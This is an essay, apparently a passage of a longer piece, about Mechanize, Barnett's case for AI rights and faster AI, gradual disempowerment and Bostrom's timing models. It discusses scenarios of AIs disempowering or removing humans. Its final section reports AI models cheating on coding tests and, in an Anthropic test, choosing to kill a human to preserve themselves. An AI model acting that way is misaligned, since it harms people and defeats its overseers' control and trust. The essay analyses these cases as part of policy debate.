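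In a job advertisement for its first line of business, Mechanize offered $300,000 a year or more to people who had just graduated or were about to. The recruits would devise tasks, run the best available models on them, and revise each task until it was rigorous and fair. They would also direct coding agents, which the company hoped would replace programmers, and notice when the agents were "failing in subtle ways".

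Mechanize may have been aiming to automate ordinary jobs, but starting with software also strengthened the critics' case. AI companies consist largely of people who write software, and a model that can do more of that work can help build its successor.

### Barnett's reasons and Kulveit's objection

In their joint announcement, the founders make an economic case for automation, arguing that it would bring abundance, higher living standards and new goods. They do not mention rights for AIs. Barnett had argued for such rights in his own name, and his posts do not commit Besiroglu, Erdil or the company to the idea.

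Later in 2025, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Barnett had changed his mind, and Barnett explained how he connected the two. Kulveit had found a 2023 comment in which Barnett described what he considered the most likely way for AI to end in disaster. In that scenario, AI's share of economic output rises from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years. People retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and they hand over the real power while keeping their titles. At first almost all the AIs are happy to work for humans, though their values differ slightly from human values. Competition and cultural change then alter those values until the AIs decide they would be better off ignoring humans, who end up disempowered or extinct.

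Barnett had called this outcome "somewhat likely" and "very bad". He wasn't sure what to do about it, because it could happen even if alignment worked almost perfectly and no AI deceived anyone. He put its probability at no more than 50%, mainly because people might use AI to foresee the danger and find ways to reduce it.

It seemed to Kulveit that Barnett still predicted much the same future, but now saw it as inevitable and good and was trying to bring it about sooner. He also thought Barnett had forgotten his own earlier reasons for believing that people could avoid it. Kulveit took this as support for the charge that the founders were smart people doing evil things and inventing smart justifications for them.

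Barnett answered that his views had changed on several questions, but less than Kulveit thought. The 2023 story was still his best guess about how things could go wrong, but his moral objection had been, and still was, mainly to violent disempowerment. He thought peaceful disempowerment would probably be good or at least neutral, and he hoped his work would enable it, with AIs gaining power gradually through legal rights, trade and cooperation. He wanted this to happen soon because faster medical and economic progress would save and improve lives, an argument he later developed at length.

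This clears up some of the apparent contradiction, but the 2023 story also begins with peaceful disempowerment, as people hire AIs, come to depend on them and willingly hand over control. The disaster comes later, when AIs that already run everything stop following human instructions. A company that speeds up the first stage needs a reason to expect that the disaster won't follow. Barnett's case for AI rights offers one, since AIs that own property would benefit from laws that protect it. But those laws protect humans only as long as AIs gain from including us.

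It is also unclear how Mechanize's product would lead to AI rights. Companies use its environments to train models to complete whatever task an employer sets, and those companies still own the models. If employers prefer obedient AIs, as Finnveden expected, environments that make those AIs more useful could leave fewer jobs for free AIs. Barnett could still say that capable agents have to exist before anyone will take their rights seriously, but legislators would have to grant those rights.

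### What people would live on

In January 2025, Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could lose influence over their institutions without a hostile AI or a sudden seizure of power. The paper argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, which gives them some leverage even where they have no vote. If AIs do the work more cheaply, companies and governments can manage without people and have less reason to care what they want. A change in one institution can also speed up change in another, as when automated companies use their wealth to influence the law.

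Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares automated economies with states that live off oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less need to keep its citizens educated, productive and content. Norway is the obvious exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found its oil. This suggests that people should secure their place in the system before their labour loses its value. Faster automation would leave them less time to do so.

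On the EA Forum, a critic of Mechanize applied this to trade, the mechanism Barnett favours. If your labour is worth nothing but your land and savings are still valuable, others gain more by robbing you than by trading with you. The critic thought this was roughly why humans don't trade with most other species. In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace holds because each side expects to gain from thousands of future exchanges. People with nothing useful left to sell can't offer those gains, though they might still rent out what they own.

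In Barnett's thread with Kulveit, another commenter asked how people would provide for themselves. Barnett listed interest, dividends, the sale of assets, government welfare, charity and help from relatives. He also expected some jobs, perhaps in childcare, to survive because customers prefer a human. He thought there would be enough new wealth for these sources to give most people an adequate standard of living, "if not incredibly high".

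The arithmetic supports him more than one might expect. Gifts and charity made up roughly 3% of household spending in the figures he cited in 2023. If automation made the economy 100 times as large and its owners gave away 3% of their income, their gifts would be worth three times today's entire economy. Even very selfish owners could keep everyone comfortable if enough of the gifts reached the people who needed them.

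But those figures are for humans, who often give to people they know, and don't measure what AIs would give if they owned most of the wealth. Dividends are little use to people who have no shares, and the commenter who pressed him on this expected jobs reserved for humans to be "a rounding error" beside the number of people who now need work. People with neither property nor one of those jobs would rely on welfare, charity or family.

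Growth may also fail to make everything cheap, since nobody can make much more land and AIs might outbid people for it. One commenter imagined AIs lawfully buying up farmland and using it for something else, until large numbers of people could no longer feed themselves. Another worried that AIs might fairly and legally acquire all the rights to water. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died as a result, and said it would be equally bad if humans were to blame. He thought such an outcome unlikely because supporting everyone would be so easy.

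I don't think this answers Kulveit, whose worry is about motive.

Barnett shows that supporting everyone would cost little, but Kulveit asks why those in power would keep doing it. Pensioners may be the best evidence for Barnett, since rich countries support them at great expense even though they do little paid work. But pensioners vote, many have children with jobs, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves. In a fully automated economy, only the first of those protections would remain, and votes help only if governments still have to obey them.

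### The Google deal

In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. The valuation included the new money, so the investors received a little under 2% of the company. One of them was Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

By August, Google and Mechanize were discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). The terms could still change, but as reported, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Mechanize would remain a separate company and could license the same technology to others.

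Business Insider reported on 11 September that the deal was complete, in an article that Simplify reproduces. Besiroglu, until then Mechanize's chief executive, had become a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and more than a dozen other former employees had moved to Google. Guive Assadi, previously the chief of staff, now described himself as Mechanize's chief executive. The companies did not disclose the final terms, so the price may differ from the $1.5 billion discussed in August.

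Google had made similar deals before. In 2025 it agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, an AI coding company, and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Companies usually structure deals this way to attract less attention from competition authorities than a full takeover would.

Most of the people who moved from Mechanize went to work on *midtraining*, the stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and the final training that shapes its behaviour. They now help to build Google's main AI models, although the company they had originally joined was betting on automating ordinary labour. This supports the forum commenters who had doubted that the two kinds of work could be kept separate. Business Insider did not report whether Barnett or Erdil had also moved.

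## The case for speeding up AI and the replies to it, 2025 and 2026

Barnett had told Kulveit that he wanted faster AI because it would save and improve lives. He defended this at more length in 2026, in LessWrong comments on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI would bring medical advances that could save billions of people who are alive now.
2. A pause in AI development would block those advances by force, and so would harm these people.
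3. Violent disempowerment is unlikely.
4. A pause would not make it much less likely.

One commenter disputed the second premise, arguing that a delayed cure is a benefit forgone rather than a harm, and that nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering one. Barnett answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation that would save your life. But the surgeon in his analogy endangers nobody else. If the operation had some chance of killing everyone in the hospital, stopping it might be right, so the second premise depends on the two premises about risk. Barnett admitted that his case depends "in large part on the risk being low".

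A low risk isn't quite enough to justify speeding up AI, though, because it also matters how much haste adds to that risk. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI ended all those deaths, bringing it forward by a year would save about 62 million people. If the hurry also raised the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would kill more people on average than it saved, even without counting future generations. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which Barnett has mostly asserted rather than defended.

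### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a *person-affecting view*, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

His simplest model offers a choice between now and never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the AI works out well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it works out badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching the AI is better for life expectancy if

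(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the source of the "96%" that people quote in the LessWrong thread. The limit falls to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to the average life.

A commenter noticed that Bostrom also lets *x* stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same calculation favours killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. Barnett objected similarly when another critic treated 96% as the paper's conclusion, and pointed to the more complicated models later in the paper.

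Waiting can be worthwhile in those models. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's delay then removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so the delay also lowers the average person's chance of such a life by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's delay removes 5 points of risk and the deaths take away little more than 1 point, so it is worth waiting over nine years.

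Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. Discounting makes distant years count for less, which shrinks the prize of living for centuries. Diminishing utility means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would die at 30 than to someone who would die at 1,390. The table gives the best delay when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
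|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life is twice as good after AI | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Both of these, with diminishing utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If the risk starts at 5% or less, the best delay is zero in every row. Barnett's argument depends on this case, and he doesn't have to defend a figure close to 97%.

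Progress in ordinary medicine can matter more than any of these adjustments, because waiting does less harm if fewer people die in the meantime. In a scenario where the AI is ready now with a 50% risk, and safety research goes quickly at first and then slows, the best pause is 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years if other medicine has already brought death rates down to the level that Bostrom hopes for from AI, and to almost 15 years if people also discount the future less. A critic in the comments complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Barnett replied that the paper addresses the possibility directly. The critic is right, because the paper works out what would follow from such progress but doesn't estimate its likelihood.

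I think the death rate is a bigger problem. If one person in 40 died each year, there would be about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people's deaths are decades away, so the assumed rate greatly overstates the harm of a short delay. With realistic death rates in the table's first row, a starting risk of 20% would justify a delay of roughly ten years instead of eight months, though a starting risk of 5% would still justify none. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 5% or 20%, and in an earlier comment about MIRI, Barnett had said only that he put the chance of doom this century below 20%.

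Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the AI exists, then perhaps pause before deploying it fully, since researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. A company like Mechanize can help AI arrive sooner, but the pause requires developers who are willing to stop, and Bostrom notes that a leader has little room to pause when its rivals are only months behind. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and called such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

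### People who do not exist yet

Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculations leave out much of what living people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Habryka more harshly compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he wanted to see what followed from the view and did not hold it as the whole truth about ethics.

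Barnett defended it more warmly. He granted that people care somewhat about humanity's future but thought they care much more about themselves and their families. He pointed out that people everywhere are having fewer children and that political debate is nearly all about people alive today. Even climate policy, an apparent exception, keeps giving way to the demand for cheap fuel. He also quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way".

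The birth rate is poor evidence for this, because someone who wants no children can still be appalled at the thought of there being no more people. Habryka suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died.

The survey also supports Barnett less than his quotation suggests. Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction. But more people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and most did when the alternative was a very good future. Barnett expects AI to bring a very good future, so the last version of the question is closest to his case.

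Even a modest concern for descendants changes Bostrom's results. One commenter reran the first model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Average life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, but at Bostrom's death rate about a quarter of the people alive today would die during the wait.

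Barnett separately argues against *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Many people had told him that acceleration would be wrong even if the risk were low, because so many future lives are at stake. He rejects this argument whatever the level of risk. If more than 10²³ people might one day exist and each has significant moral weight, the billions alive now count for almost nothing in comparison. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 100 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Barnett calls this a "ghastly moral stance".

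It is a good objection to adding up all possible lives at full value. But in his quick take of April 2024, Barnett wrote that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points. By Bostrom's simplest calculation he should accept, because a 60% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 840 years, compared with 40 without the cure. Something else must be holding him back. It may be caution about gambling with people's lives, or some concern for humanity's future, since he said in the same post that he sympathised with many longtermist intuitions.

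If it is the second, he already gives future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone else, and his critics can do the same. If someone cares about all future generations combined as much as about the people alive today, extinction is twice as bad as it would be if only the living counted. The extra risk worth running to get AI a year sooner then falls from about 0.75 percentage points to a little under 0.4. This limit is stricter, but it still gives substantial weight to the living.

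### Trade with something much stronger

Barnett is confident that the risk is low mostly because he expects, as he argued in 2024, that AIs will improve gradually and never form a single bloc against humans. He has since added that AIs will need protection from one another, and that robbing humans would weaken the property rules that keep their own wealth safe. Similarly, he thinks societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80 partly because 70-year-olds would wonder whether they were next.

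But a group can respect its own members' property and ignore everyone else's. European settlers in the Americas enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. The deterrent works only if AIs see robbing humans as a precedent for robbing AIs.

An older argument is that the strong don't bother to trade with the weak, often put as "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, had already disputed the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we couldn't take. Barnett used the example of mosquitoes. If we could offer them a steady supply of stored blood in return for never biting anyone, they would have a reliable source of food and we would be rid of several tropical diseases. In his view, we have no such deal because mosquitoes can't understand an offer or keep a promise, not because we are vastly more powerful than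 they are.

Exterminating mosquitoes would also stop the bites, but Barnett argued that a rational agent looks for the cheapest way to get what it wants. Wiping them out would be very difficult and would damage the environment, whereas providing them with stored blood from cattle or pigs would be fairly easy. Better technology may make extermination cheaper, but it should make blood cheaper too, so anyone who expects extermination to become the cheaper option has to explain why its cost would fall faster.

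That is a fair demand, but the costs come at different times. Suppose feeding the mosquitoes costs 1 unit a year and exterminating them costs 30 units once. The total cost of feeding is lower for the first 30 years and higher after that, even if both prices always fall together. An AI that plans centuries ahead would care about the later years.

A commenter replied that the comparison does not extend this far. The deal amounts to paying mosquitoes to stop harming us, and humans may have no such leverage over a much stronger AI. Keeping us alive would also take resources from the AI, since we need land, sunlight and a tolerable temperature. The AI would have to remove us only once and could use the space and energy from then on.

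Barnett answered that he had meant only to refute the general rule that the strong wipe out the weak instead of trading with them. The mosquito example is enough for that. To show that humans would be safe, he would need to show that AIs would continue to lose less by leaving us alone than by removing us, or that other AIs would punish the attempt. He doubts that the idea of a single superintelligence facing humanity alone is meaningful, so the disagreement depends on how many powerful AIs there will be and whose side they will take.

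### The two Mechanize essays

Barnett and his co-founders also made their case on Mechanize's website. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nobody can choose between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, because replacing workers will be far more competitive and so someone will do it. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from running into a valley.

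Their evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies have held back nuclear power, but they could use coal and gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and they spread despite efforts to limit them. Human cloning looks like a better counterexample, though Barnett and colleagues say its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear.

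Mechanize's essay cites the Aztecs as a people who developed much the same technology as the Spanish. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. He also argued that governments and investors had made renewable energy competitive by backing it years before it was profitable, and he thinks people could likewise put money and talent into AI that keeps human workers useful. He noted that Mechanize was trying to hire engineers, and argued that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable have no need to work for it.

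The founders can reply that they claim only that the outcome is fixed, and that they still see a choice about "whether to hasten this technological revolution". But if people can change the timing, a pause can change it too. And if other companies would build the same thing six months later, Mechanize deserves credit only for bringing the benefits six months sooner. Inevitability is a strong objection to banning AI forever but a weak one to a temporary pause. The people who want a pause mostly hope to use the time to make AI safer, and whether that is worth the wait depends on the risk.

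The founders addressed the risk in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book compares AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having offspring and produced people who love ice cream. It argues that training an AI to be helpful might likewise give it desires that nobody could have guessed. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very likely grow up to condemn it too.

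The founders' main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions anyone can check before the disaster. When an AI is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares say its makers trained it to seem so. The founders compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do list bad behaviour, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, but to the founders it seems human rather than alien.

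That is less comforting than they make it sound, since humans have also seized power and killed people who were in the way. We also trust the coworker because we have known many coworkers. On the EA Forum, a reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand for purely empirical evidence. When Barnett had earlier accused MIRI of unfalsifiability, another commenter replied that if two people agree that a fire will grow in a room with a dog in it, and disagree only about whether the dog will die, nothing they see beforehand can settle it, and the optimist's theory is as untestable as the pessimist's.

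The two sides disagree about whether people can make AI safe by trial and error. Barnett and his colleagues say trial and error made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once a failed AI can kill everyone, so the methods must already work the first time an AI is that strong. Barnett and his colleagues doubt that the line will be so sharp. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend time in a similar middle range where people can notice and correct problems.

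### What existing AIs show about legal rights

Barnett and colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. They accept that AIs misbehave in smaller ways, and think the most plausible future risks are those already seen in existing systems, such as flattering users and cheating to get a good score. In two cases on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, AIs went beyond what anyone had authorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves.

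Neither case directly tests whether AIs with legal rights would cooperate. The models had no property, income or legal standing to lose, and Barnett could say that this is exactly what he wants to change. A right to refuse deletion might have removed the motive for killing in Anthropic's scenario, but it is harder to see how rights would stop the cheating. A model that can't finish a coding task is already free to admit it, and if it has learned to pursue only a good score, wages and property would give it no reason to do so. A fair test would need agents with lasting goals, an income they could spend on those goals, and a chance to gain more by breaking a contract than by keeping it.
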